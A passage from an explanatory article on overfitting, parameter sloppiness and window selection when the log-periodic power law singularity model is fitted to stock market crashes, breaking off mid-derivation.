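# Overfitting and model selection in curves fitted to short financial time series

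## What is being fitted when a curve is fitted to a crash?

A model overfits when it adapts to the noise in one sample of data and so predicts new data worse. Model selection is the choice between models of the same data, and avoiding overfitting is a large part of it. Both problems are severe when curves are fitted to stock market crashes, because prices are noisy, crashes are rare, and a researcher who fits a curve to a past crash already knows when it happened.

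The log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model has been at the centre of this argument since the 1990s. It is a seven-parameter curve of accelerating growth, with ever faster oscillations, that ends at a critical time, the date on which a bubble is expected to stop. A bubble, loosely, is a period in which a price climbs far above what the asset's future income would justify. Older papers call the model LPPL, or JLS after Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette, who gave it its economic derivation. It is still in use, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether artificial intelligence is in a financial bubble, includes the formula as a standard one. Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, credit it with many successful predictions, while Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, suspects that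 many of its detections are noise.

Other flexible models of crashes include cusp catastrophe models, in which the price jumps between two levels once slowly changing conditions pass a threshold, and simulations of populations of traders. For example, Seyrich and Sornette (2016), in *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior*, produced bubbles and crashes from an artificial network of traders without fitting any actual prices.

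### Prices, residuals and windows

A price series is a list of prices of one asset or index at regular intervals, such as the closing value of the Dow Jones average on each trading day. Analysts usually take the natural logarithm of each price, the log price, because equal percentage changes then become equal distances. A rise from 100 to 110 and one from 1,000 to 1,100 both add about 0.095. The change in log price from one day to the next is the return, which for small moves is nearly the percentage change. On a plot of log price, growth at a constant rate is a straight line. If the line bends upward, growth is faster than exponential, and the LPPLS model describes that bend.

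A parameter is a number in a formula that the analyst can adjust to make the formula follow the data. A straight line has two, its level and its slope. Once the parameters have values, each day has a residual, the gap between the actual log price and the curve. Least squares picks the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The fitting window is the range of dates included in that sum. In one example from *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2011), the window for the Shanghai Composite index runs from 12 March to 10 October 2007.

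The in-sample fit is how closely the curve follows the prices inside the window. An out-of-sample forecast is a prediction for data not used to choose or estimate the model. Least squares makes the in-sample fit as good as the formula allows, but it uses no prices from after the window, so a small sum of squares does not guarantee that the curve will predict those prices well.

The usual alternative to a fitted curve is a random walk, a series whose next change nobody can predict from its past, with or without a steady average drift. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed it as a model of prices in 1900 (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017, *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*). Economists later explained why prices might behave this way. If traders noticed a pattern that predicted a rise, they would buy at once, and their buying would remove the pattern. Over a few hundred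 days, a random walk often resembles a trend, a peak or an acceleration.

A century of daily closes contains some 25,000 prices but few crashes. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, counted 2,789 unbroken declines of more than 1% in the Dow between 1900 and 1994, and only three stood apart, in 1914, 1929 and 1987. If the largest falls had been as rare as the pattern of the smaller ones implied, a fall of 23.6%, the size of the third largest, would have happened about once in 180 centuries. They took this as evidence that crashes have a cause of their own. If they are right, there were only three examples of that cause on Wall Street in 95 years. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Each fit uses one window leading to one event, so adding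 more days from the same bubble gives no information about the next one.

### From imitating traders to a formula

The curve is older than its economic explanation. Sornette and Johansen write in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that the search for such patterns began in 1991, when Sornette was working on the failure of pressure tanks for the Ariane rockets. Sornette and others applied the idea to earthquakes in 1995 and to financial crashes soon after. *Crashes as Critical Points* later derived the curve from the behaviour of investors.

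The model begins with noise traders, investors who act on one another's opinions rather than on information about the asset's value. Each holds one of two opinions, buy or sell. At each moment a trader forms an opinion from those of a few neighbours, weighted by a strength of imitation K, and from a private random impulse of strength σ. When K is small relative to σ, buyers and sellers roughly cancel out. As K approaches a critical value, larger and larger groups come to agree, until a slight push can tip most of the market to the same side, causing a crash if that side is "sell". Physicists use the same mathematics to describe how atoms line up in a magnet.

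Next comes the risk of a crash. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that the crash happens in the next instant, given that it has not happened yet. Johansen and colleagues suppose that K drifts smoothly up to its critical value, which it reaches at the critical time t_c, and that the hazard rate grows in the same way as the traders' sensitivity to a push. In a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, this makes the hazard rate a power of the time remaining. In a hierarchical network, with a few very well-connected participants and many poorly connected ones, an oscillation appears on top:

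h(t) = (t_c − t)^(m−1) [B′ + C′ cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ′)]

With m between 0 and 1, the power (t_c − t)^(m−1) grows without limit as t approaches t_c. Brée and Joseph point out that the smooth rise of K and the link between imitation and hazard are assumed without justification.

The third step brings in rational investors, who will hold an asset that may crash only if its growth makes up for the danger. Suppose a crash would take 20% off the price and has a 1% chance of happening on a given day. The expected loss is 0.2%, so the price has to rise by about 0.2% on a day without a crash for investors to break even on average. If the chance of a crash doubles, so must the rise. In general, the growth rate before the crash equals κh(t), where κ is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy and h(t) is the chance of a crash per unit of time. In this model the price accelerates because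 the danger is growing, contrary to the everyday idea that risk pushes prices down.

All that remains is to add up the growth over time. The integral of (t_c − t)^(m−1) is −(t_c − t)^m / m, and the oscillating term integrates in a similar way, so the result is

ln E[p(t)] = A + (t_c − t)^m [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)]

where B = −κB′/m and C = −κC′/√(m² + ω²). E[p(t)] is the expected price on condition that no crash has yet occurred; actual prices scatter around it, because the model also contains a random-walk term. Some papers write E[ln p(t)] on the left, with the same right-hand side.

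The data for fitting this formula are prices and dates, not K, σ or the network of traders. A fit is therefore evidence only about the final formula in the derivation, which other mechanisms could also produce. Sornette and Johansen acknowledge that many systems far from a critical point also show log-periodic oscillations.

### The seven parameters

The ranges below come from Filimonov and Sornette and from *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (Gerlach, Demos and Sornette, 2018), which applied later, mostly wider ranges to Bitcoin.

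| Parameter | Effect on the curve | Filimonov and Sornette | Gerlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | log price at the critical time | no limit | no limit |
| B | size of the climb towards A | below 0 | below 0 |
| m | how sharply growth speeds up | 0.1 to 0.9 | between 0 and 1 |
| C | size of the oscillations | between −1 and 1 | limited relative to B |
| ω | how quickly oscillations follow one another | 6 to 13 | 4 to 25 |
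| φ | shifts the oscillations sideways | no limit | no limit |
| t_c | date on which the curve ends | after the window | after the window, by less than its length |

The exponent m must be above 0 for the price to stay finite at t_c, and below 1 for growth to accelerate. At m = 1 the trend would be ordinary exponential growth. With m = 0.33, the trend grows 4.7 times as fast ten days before t_c as it did a hundred days before. With m = 0.9, the ratio is only 1.26, a bend that few people could see in noisy prices.

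The frequency ω determines how quickly the oscillations shorten, with each crest closer to t_c than the one before it by a constant factor of e^(2π/ω). For ω = 6.36 the factor is about 2.7, so crests might fall 270, 100, 37 and 14 days before t_c. Filimonov and Sornette set a lower and an upper limit on ω, because an oscillation that is too slow merges into the trend and one that is too fast fits random noise.

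The number of oscillations between the window's start t_1 and its end t_2 is (ω/2π) ln[(t_c − t_1)/(t_c − t_2)]. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) tested their fitting method on artificial series of 240 days, a typical length for a bubble in their case studies, ending 60 days before the critical time t_c. With their value of ω = 10, such a series contains 2.6 oscillations, and with ω = 6.36 it would contain 1.6. Hundreds of daily prices thus contain about two repetitions of the pattern. Gerlach and colleagues require at least 2.5 oscillations, but only where the oscillations are of appreciable size.

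Johansen and Sornette, in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, treat four of the curve's seven parameters, A, B, C and φ, as units and t_c as particular to each event, so only m and ω should recur from one bubble to the next. From fits to more than thirty crashes they put m at 0.33 ± 0.18 and ω at 6.36 ± 1.56. The claim to have found a common pattern therefore depends on how narrow these ranges are and whether new crashes fall inside them. When Brée and Joseph fitted the curve to their 11 Hang Seng crashes, seven fell inside them. The accepted range of ω has also not settled. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), on the Tehran stock exchange, uses 6 to 13, a third of the width of the range for Bitcoin. The choice of range changes the model's flexibility, meaning how wide a range of data it can follow, while the number of parameters stays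 at seven.

The limit on C matters for a different reason. A probability cannot be negative, so if the derivation holds, the hazard rate cannot be negative either, and the fitted curve can never slope downward. That requires m|B| to be at least |C|√(m² + ω²). Brée and Joseph found that many published fits broke this rule. Sornette and colleagues called their point "well taken and convincing", but suggested that some bubbles may not obey the rule. They also describe it as a basic filter in current work, yet the curve behind their own artificial series (m = 0.7, B = −0.1, C = 0.02, ω = 10) breaks it, since 0.07 is less than 0.20. Gerlach and colleagues accept fits in which m|B| is only half of ω|C|, which also allows curves that fall in places. So researchers often fit the formula as a description of price shapes, without requiring it to be consistent with the theory of crash risk from which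 it was derived.

### Which events the model covers

The critical time, t_c, is the end of the bubble, which is not necessarily the date of a crash. *Crashes as Critical Points* treats it as the most probable time for a crash, but the crash can come earlier, and there is some probability that it never comes. The argument depends on that last possibility, because if a crash were certain, rational investors would get out beforehand and the bubble could not form. The formula does not describe the price after t_c. Filimonov and Sornette allow that the bubble may end in a large crash or only in a change of the average growth rate. A fitted date is therefore hard to score unless the forecaster has said in advance what would count as an end.

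The model also leaves out crashes caused by outside news. Johansen and Sornette searched stock, currency, bond and gold markets for falls too large to belong with the ordinary ones and found 49. They classed 25 as endogenous, the climax of a bubble that grew inside the market, and 22 as exogenous, the response to an external shock; the other two were part of a long Japanese decline. Their examples of endogenous crashes are October 1929 and the dot-com crash of April 2000. They attribute exogenous crashes to events such as the German invasion of France and the Low Countries in May 1940 and President Nixon's resignation and pardon in 1974. Sornette and colleagues later put the endogenous share at about two-thirds, which is closer to the share for stock indices alone (19 of 31) than for all the markets together (25 of 49). *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021) uses the LPPLS formula to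 examine whether that year's crash was endogenous or exogenous.

But the sorting relies on the curve itself. Johansen and Sornette define a crash as endogenous if the LPPLS pattern is present and take its absence as a sign of an exogenous crash, so the 25 cases cannot also serve as evidence that endogenous crashes follow the pattern. Nor does a crash without the pattern count against the model, because the definition puts it outside the model's scope. They did look for separate confirmation, and report that crashes without the pattern generally had major news behind them while crashes with it had none. This is some evidence, but how much news is enough to explain a fall is a matter of judgement once the fall has happened.

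## Why can a curve fit one crash closely and forecast nothing?

Prices in any window combine a pattern, if there is one, with noise that will not recur. Least squares fits the curve to both, because it minimizes the residuals without distinguishing pattern from noise.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that each observation y is the value of an unknown pattern f plus noise. The noise averages zero, has variance σ², and is independent from one observation to the next. An analyst fits a curve f̂ to one sample and uses it to predict a new observation at the same point. Over many repetitions, the average squared error of that prediction is

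E[(y_new − f̂)²] = σ² + (E[f̂] − f)² + Var(f̂)

The first term is irreducible noise, the error that would remain even if f were known exactly. The middle term is the squared bias. Bias is the difference between the true pattern and the average of the curves that the formula would give on different samples. A straight line has a large bias where the pattern bends. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the fitted curve changes from one sample to the next.

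A more flexible formula usually has less bias, because it can come close to more patterns, and more variance, because it also follows more of the noise. Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, drew 20 points from a parabola with added noise and fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 9. Each extra degree lowered the in-sample error or left it the same, because a polynomial of degree 6 can match any polynomial of degree 5 by setting its last coefficient to zero. Choosing by in-sample fit would therefore have meant picking degree 9. Shalizi then drew 20,000 new points from the same source. The parabola predicted these best. The flat and straight lines suffered from bias, and the high-degree polynomials did far worse than their in-sample fit had suggested.

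The best degree depends on the pattern and the amount of data. In a similar exercise with 30 points, Rigon found the lowest expected error at degree 5 (*Optimism, Conflicts, and Trade-offs*).

### What seven parameters cost

The prediction error added by flexibility can be calculated exactly for a formula that is linear in its parameters, such as a polynomial. Suppose we fit p parameters to n observations and the formula can reproduce the true pattern, so the bias is zero.

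Think of the n noise values as a single arrow in a space of n dimensions. Its squared length is nσ² on average, and since the noise is independent, each of n perpendicular directions carries σ² of it. A formula with p parameters can move the curve in p of those directions. Least squares uses all of them to get closer to the data, so the curve absorbs pσ² of noise and leaves (n − p)σ² in the residuals. Dividing by n gives the average in-sample error:

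σ²(1 − p/n)

The absorbed noise has not disappeared. It has pushed the curve away from the true pattern by a mean squared distance of pσ²/n. New observations at the same points bring noise of their own, which has nothing to do with that displacement, so the two add up:

σ²(1 + p/n)

The gap between the two errors, which statisticians call optimism, is 2σ²p/n. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the same expression for least squares.

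A curve with 7 parameters fitted to 30 points has an in-sample error of 0.77σ² and an error on fresh data of 1.23σ², which is 61% larger. With 240 points, the errors are 0.97σ² and 1.03σ², a difference of only about 6%. By this calculation, a seven-parameter curve fitted to a year of daily prices should overfit very little.

But the calculation rests on four assumptions that fitting curves to past crashes breaks: the new data lie at the same points as the old, the noise is independent, the formula is linear in its parameters, and nobody chose the window after seeing what followed.

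### Beyond the end of the window

A forecast concerns dates after the window, where there are no data to constrain the curve. The variance of a fitted curve at a point x₀ is σ² x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, where σ² is the noise variance and X is the matrix of inputs used in the fit. For p parameters fitted to n data points, this variance averages σ²p/n inside the window, but it grows outside. The table gives the variance for two formulas fitted to 30 daily values.

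| Where the curve is read | Straight line (2 parameters) | Degree-6 polynomial (7 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the window | 0.07σ² | 0.23σ² |
| Last day of the window | 0.13σ² | 0.81σ² |
| One day later | 0.14σ² | 4.1σ² |
| Five days later | 0.20σ² | about 370σ² |

Five days after the window, the polynomial typically misses by about 19 times the size of the daily noise, even though it has the right form and fits the 30 days well. The size of this error does not carry over to the LPPLS model, which is not a polynomial and whose parameters are limited. But LPPLS errors also grow beyond the window, and the critical time t_c that the model forecasts always lies there.

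Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, the average error is never smaller at newly drawn points than at the old ones. They draw the new points from the same range as the old, whereas future dates always fall outside it.

In *Are financial crashes predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues (1999) measured the forecast errors of a different extrapolation method, proposed by the physicists Gluzman and Yukalov, which predicts the next month-end price from the last few. On the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1990 to early 1998, the method's average error was 5.8% to 12.3%, depending on whether it used three, four or five months of prices. The average error was 2.8% for the no-change forecast, which predicts that the next price will equal the present one.

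### Prices accumulate their shocks

In a random walk, each price is the previous price plus a new shock, and the shocks never fade. A lucky week in January raises every later price in the window. Neighbouring prices are therefore almost the same, and 240 daily closes hold far less information about a trend than 240 independent observations would. This makes the low p/n less reassuring, because n was a count of independent observations.

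The standard measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. When the data are independent noise, the R² of a straight line shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, showed that a straight line fitted to a trendless random walk has an R² of about 0.44, however long the series. They also found that conventional tests for a trend were strongly biased towards finding one. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the theory and confirmed that the usual F test does not reliably tell a trend from a random walk.

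The swings around the line are just as misleading. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, found that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves an apparent cycle, with the strongest period at 0.83 of the sample length. So a random walk tends to look like a trend with about 1.2 swings around it, whether the window is 50 days or 500, compared with around two swings in a typical LPPLS fit.

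Huang, Johansen, Sornette and colleagues (1999) discovered a related effect while studying earthquakes. In *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data*, they showed that a running total of noise over a finite stretch tends to have about 1.5 oscillations. If the data are evenly spaced in the logarithm of time, these oscillations are log-periodic, like those of the LPPLS model. Huang and colleagues attributed almost all the log-periodicity in 27 aftershock sequences to this effect.

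In a 240-day window that ends 60 days before t_c, 1.5 oscillations would correspond to ω ≈ 5.9, well inside the range of 6.36 ± 1.56 that Johansen and Sornette report for crashes. However, daily prices are evenly spaced in ordinary time, and Huang and colleagues found that summing data at regular intervals can also destroy a real log-periodic signal. The agreement could be a coincidence, and simulated prices can test whether it is.

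Accumulated shocks can also make unrelated series look related. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and tested whether one explained the other. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 76% of the runs. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the false alarm rate rose to 96%, and the average R², corrected for the number of variables, reached 0.59. When they used changes in the series instead of levels, the corrected R² fell to about zero and the false alarm rate to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock for 1947 to 1962, in which the corrected R² was 0.99 on levels and −0.03 on changes.

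Even a correct curve can fit prices closely and predict returns poorly. Suppose that during a bubble the expected daily return climbs steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over 240 trading days, while random daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%. The true curve then accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in log price, but only a third of one percent of the variation in returns. A chart of the curve drawn through prices shows the close fit to prices, but someone who knows today's price and wants to predict tomorrow's depends on the fit to returns.

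Fitting returns does not fully solve the problem. The trend in the example is real and adds up to a large gain over several months, but it is almost invisible from day to day. Granger and Newbold advised building models of both levels and changes and interpreting them together. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, found that spurious regression can also affect forecasts of stock returns.

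The LPPLS model contains a random-walk term, which implies that deviations from the curve accumulate. Fitting log prices by least squares ignores this accumulation. This matters most for forecasts, because accumulated shocks make them more uncertain with each day ahead.

In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) fitted one straight trend to US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to the 1980s. The two forecasts were not close to each other or to the actual figures. The error bands, which assumed that deviations from the trend are temporary, were much too narrow.

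### Why counting parameters is not enough

In *A Meeting with Enrico Fermi* (2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled how Fermi dismissed his calculations in 1953 by quoting a well-known warning about parameters. Fermi said that the mathematician John von Neumann used to claim he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth.

One is enough. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, uses the function

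f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

where x counts the observations, τ is a fixed whole number that sets the precision, and α is the only parameter. With a suitable α, the function reproduces any list of values.

A simpler version of Boué's formula shows how one number can store several values. In binary, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10. Writing their digits one after another gives α = 0.110110, and the first two digits give the first value. Multiplying α by four and dropping the whole-number part moves the digits two places to the left, so the first two digits now give the second value. Repeating the step gives the third. Boué's formula does the same thing with a smooth function.

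Boué stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 in a single number, α, with about 230 decimal digits. The function that decodes α follows the index closely for those 95 days. From day 96 it depends on digits that contain no data, so its predictions jump randomly within the range of the earlier prices.

Ordinary fitting programs don't work with 230 digits, so nobody will overfit a crash in this way by accident. Fitting the frequency of a wave is a more realistic danger. By a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, the curve y = sin(ωx) can pass as close as one likes to any set of heights between −1 and 1, if ω may be as large as necessary and no combination of nonzero whole-number multiples of the positions x adds up to zero. Days numbered 1, 2 and 3 fail this condition, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

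But the LPPLS curve oscillates in ln(t_c − t), and for almost any t_c those logarithms meet the condition even though the days are evenly spaced. With no limit on ω and C, the seven-parameter curve could therefore pass close to every daily price in any window.

Limits on ω prevent this, and fitting a sine wave to 240 values of independent noise with variance σ² shows how much they matter. If the frequency is chosen in advance, fitting the wave's height and phase removes 2σ² from the sum of squares on average, as any two linear parameters would. An analyst who instead tries all 119 frequencies at which the wave completes a whole number of cycles within the window, and keeps the best, removes about 10.7σ² on average. That is as much as 11 linear parameters would remove, although the formula has only three parameters. Choosing between just two of these frequencies removes 3σ² on average, which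 matches the number of parameters.

In the 240-day window that ends 60 days before t_c, restricting ω to between 6 and 13 allows 1.5 to 3.3 oscillations, enough for about two distinct frequencies. The range of 4 to 25 that Gerlach and colleagues used for Bitcoin allows 1.0 to 6.4 oscillations, so the curve can fit many more price histories. According to Shalizi, what matters is how many different functions a class of models can approximate. This is a difficulty for information criteria, which penalize each parameter, and for models with more parameters than data.

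The free end date, t_c, adds flexibility of another kind, because changing it shifts every crest and moves the place where the curve steepens. Once m, ω and t_c are fixed, the formula is linear in the four remaining quantities, which are A, B and two that combine C with φ. Fitting the LPPLS model is therefore a search through a large collection of four-parameter formulas for the one that best fits the sample. The expression σ²(1 + p/n) applies to a formula that the analyst fixed beforehand, so it understates the error of one selected for its fit.

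### Windows chosen because a crash followed

Johansen and Sornette began with 49 extreme falls and then examined the prices that led up to them. A fall therefore followed every window in the sample, and most windows ended near a peak. Selecting windows this way creates patterns by itself.

The physicists Tobias Preis, H. Eugene Stanley and colleagues reported that volatility and trading volume follow power laws around price peaks, on scales from milliseconds to years, and compared this to critical points in physics. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *Spurious trend switching phenomena in financial markets*, ran the same analysis on a plain random walk and found similar power laws. A peak is by definition higher than the prices on both sides, so the last move before it must be upward and the next one downward, whatever process generated the prices. The plain random walk did not reproduce the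 exact exponents, but a version with more realistic volatility did.

The argument also applies to the trend of the LPPLS model. Suppose we take a random walk without drift and keep only the stretches that end at their highest price in a long time. In theory, the average price k days before such a peak is below the peak by about 1.6√k times the typical daily move. With daily moves of 1%, the gap is 16% at 100 days, 8% at 25 days and 3% at 4 days. The average path climbs 8% in 75 days and another 8% in the last 25, so it accelerates.

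This average path is the LPPLS formula without oscillations, with m = 0.5 and t_c on the day of the peak. This m is in the middle of the accepted range of 0.1 to 0.9, and just inside the 0.33 ± 0.18 that Johansen and Sornette found for past crashes. Individual random walks scatter widely around the average, and selecting a known peak does not explain a climb several times as large as 1.6√k daily moves. But an accelerating rise before a known peak is, on its own, what a series with no pattern would show on average.

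A sample of known crashes also leaves out every period in which the curve fitted but no crash followed. Laloux and colleagues describe one such period. A seven-parameter log-periodic curve fitted the price of Japanese government bonds from 1993 to 1995, and in May 1995 Sornette told Jean-Pierre Aguilar, one of Laloux's colleagues, to expect a crash that autumn. Aguilar bought put options, which are contracts that gain value when a price falls. The crash did not come, and only careful trading prevented a loss.

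## Can the date of a crash be read off the fitted curve?

Sornette's warning about Japanese bonds in 1995 named only a season, but every fit of the LPPLS formula gives t_c to the day. Least squares always produces a best date, even when dates weeks or months away fit almost as well. A parameter that can change greatly while the fit hardly worsens is poorly determined, or "sloppy," a term from physicist James Sethna's group.

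### A valley in the squared error

The squared error of a formula with two parameters can be pictured as a landscape, where each point on the map is a pair of parameter values and the height of the ground is the error for that pair. The least-squares fit is the lowest point, and the ground around it is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl is round, the data determine both parameters equally well. If it is a long, narrow valley, the error rises steeply across the valley but hardly at all along it, so a little noise can move the lowest point a long way along the floor.

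The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the squared error at the minimum, which measure how sharply this bowl curves. It has a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are parameters, and each has an eigenvalue, which is the curvature along it. Moving a distance d from the minimum in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the error by about λd²/2. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, the parameters can move ten times as far in its direction for the same increase in error.

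The LPPLS formula has such a valley because a later t_c can compensate for faster oscillations. If prices show two successive crests 270 and 100 days before t_c, ω is about 6.3. A curve with t_c 30 days later and ω ≈ 7.5 has crests on the same two dates. The two curves separate clearly only at the next crest, which comes 37 days before the earlier t_c on one curve and 26 days before it on the other. A window that closes 60 days before the earlier t_c contains neither crest. The trend does little to separate the curves, since A, B and m can adjust as well. Liberatore (2010), in *Computational LPPL Fit to Financial Bubbles*, measured this dependence in actual prices and found that, near the best fit, the correlation of ω with both t_c and φ exceeded 0.9 in absolute value.

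Brée, Challet and Peirano (2013), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, computed the Hessian for the Hang Seng crash of 1987. They fitted the curve to the 834 days before the crash, started the search from 20,000 points and kept the best result. With log prices, the largest eigenvalue was 4.16 × 10⁴ and the smallest 1.86 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of about two billion, so the parameters could move about 47,000 times as far in the flattest direction as in the steepest for the same loss of fit. With ordinary prices, the eigenvalues spanned eleven orders of magnitude.

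The change in parameters that least affected the fit to log prices was almost entirely a change in t_c. For each day that t_c moved later, φ fell by about 0.2 and ω rose by about 0.03, much as in the example with the two crests. The eigenvalues stayed similarly far apart throughout the 150 days before the Hang Seng crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2007.

These ratios depend on the units of the parameters. Counting t_c in years instead of trading days would multiply the curvature along its axis by about 250², or nearly five orders of magnitude. A wide spread of eigenvalues also does not prove that the data leave a parameter undetermined, as *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) showed with models of biochemical networks. Finding the uncertainty of t_c in days requires measuring the error in t_c itself.

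### How far off is the date when the model is right?

Brée and colleagues tested whether fitting recovers the crash date when prices really do follow the curve, an assumption that Grobys's test on resampled prices calls into question. They made 1,000 artificial series by adding noise to the curve they had fitted to the 1987 crash. The noise was of a realistic size, and each day's deviation kept 94% of the previous day's. They then fitted the formula to ever longer stretches of each series. The average of the 1,000 estimated dates settled on the true one about 60 trading days before the end.

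An investor, however, has only one price history and cannot average over a thousand. In a single series, the standard deviation of the estimated date was about half the time remaining, or 30 trading days when the end was 60 trading days away. The estimates were roughly normally distributed, so at that point about two-thirds of them would fall between 30 and 90 trading days ahead, and about 95% between the present day and 120 trading days (five and a half months) ahead. An estimate has about a 13% chance of landing within five trading days of the true end, and about a 26% chance of landing within ten. Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 crash because the curve fitted it better than the other crashes, which gave worse results.

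If the same ratio had held for the warning of May 1995, about 100 trading days before the autumn, the standard deviation would have been about 50 trading days, so the bubble could have ended at any time up to about March 1996 without contradicting the forecast.

Sornette and colleagues objected that the 834-day window was too long for the seven-parameter formula. They pointed out that the formula, fitted to the S&P 500 from 1980 to September 1987, follows prices until 1985 and then stops matching them, whereas a fit that starts in July 1985 follows prices to the crash. They recommended an extended formula for long windows. The objection is fair for the Hang Seng fit, but it does not affect the 1,000 artificial series, which Brée and colleagues generated from the seven-parameter formula throughout.

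In Sornette and colleagues' own test, on the 240-day series ending 60 days before t_c, the estimated date had a standard deviation of about 20 days, a third of the time remaining. They concluded that the method has significant skill in forecasting the date. But their noise was independent from one day to the next, so the fit could average much of it away. Their curve was also unusually steep. Its trend multiplies the price by nearly 40 in 240 days, whereas the Shanghai index rose about 150% in the bubble of 2014–15. Even with these advantages, the range within two standard deviations of the true date runs from 20 to 100 days ahead.

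Noise that accumulates, as in a random walk, makes the date harder to estimate. Liberatore added a random walk to LPPLS curves and fitted the first 1,000 days, stopping 100 days before the true end date. On the five series with mild oscillations, the estimated date was 63 trading days late on average, with errors from 5 days early to 166 days late. On five with strong oscillations, it was 19 days early on average. Five series are too few for a reliable average, but Liberatore's fits to actual prices, shown below, were also late in every case.

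| Market and year of peak | Days in the window | Trading days from window to peak | Trading days from window to fitted t_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1929 | 2,440 | 27 | 344 |
| S&P 500, 1987 | 527 | 46 | 131 |
| S&P 500, 2007 | 1,000 | 71 | 105 |
| GLD, a gold fund, 2009 | 171 | 24 | 40 |

Sornette and colleagues' objection to long windows applies to the 1929 fit, which covers eight years, but hardly to the gold fund, where the fitted end was still 67% further away than the actual peak.

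Sornette and Johansen argued that the oscillations help to fix the date of the crash. In their view, the end of a smooth power law is very sensitive to noise, and the fit can "lock-in" on the oscillations to locate it. Brée and colleagues fitted actual prices with C set to zero, which removes the oscillations. They reported that the date became only slightly less precise, though they gave no figures. If that holds generally, the oscillations, the model's most distinctive feature, contribute little to forecasting the date.

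### Many windows, one history

Many forecasters now fit the curve to a range of windows and collect the crash dates it gives. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) applied this method to the Chinese bubble of 2007. It used 141 start dates for each end date, from 750 to 50 trading days earlier, and moved the end date in steps of five trading days. The 220 windows that passed the filters on the parameters each gave a critical time, and the study plotted these times as a probability density.

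Sornette and colleagues give good reasons to use more than one window. They argue that nobody can say exactly when a bubble began, so a forecast that depends on a single start date is unreliable, and that a collection of good fits is more robust than a single best fit. *Financial bubbles* (2014) adds that bubbles occur on all time scales, so the output should be a set of calibrations instead of one critical time.

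But the spread of the collected dates does not measure the full uncertainty of the forecast, because it leaves out errors that the windows have in common. A window of 750 days and one of 745 share more than 99% of their prices. If chance has pushed prices up in the last month, it affects every window that includes that month, and all the fitted dates shift together.

A simple average shows the size of the effect. If the true mean of 240 independent values with standard deviation σ is estimated twice, from all 240 and from the last 200, each estimate typically misses it by about 0.07σ. The two estimates typically differ by only 0.03σ because they share 200 values. Using that difference as the margin of error would understate the error by more than half.

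With the LPPLS curve, the spread of dates can also be too wide because some windows include prices from before the bubble, and it depends on the windows and filters the analyst chose. Brée and colleagues noted that the dates vary between windows because the fit determines t_c so poorly, and that there is no guarantee the resulting distribution is meaningful. The published ranges were narrower than the range they had found for artificial series that follow the curve exactly, so they concluded that the published ranges were probably too narrow.

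Sornette and colleagues also use the block bootstrap, which cuts the residuals from one fitted curve into blocks of, for example, 25 days, shuffles the blocks and adds them back to the curve. Fitting many such artificial series shows how much t_c varies when the noise differs. This addresses the problem of shared prices, though a 240-day window has only about ten blocks to shuffle. The method also assumes that the fitted curve is correct, so it measures the uncertainty in t_c only if the model is right.

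The best evidence for combining windows concerns the central estimate. Petrillo (2021), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, simulated 565 abrupt transitions in a chaotic physical system and took the median date from many windows. A rival method that first removed an exponential trend had errors about 100 times as large. Accuracy did not differ significantly between windows that stopped at a half, a third or a quarter of the peak value. However, a method that was equally inaccurate at all three points would also show no difference, and Petrillo describes the simulated transitions as extreme compared with financial crashes.

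### The likelihood of each date

Part of the difficulty used to be computational. In its original form, the formula has four parameters that a computer must search for, and the squared error has many separate low points in which a search can get stuck. Filimonov and Sornette removed one of the four by replacing C and φ with

C₁ = C cos φ and C₂ = C sin φ

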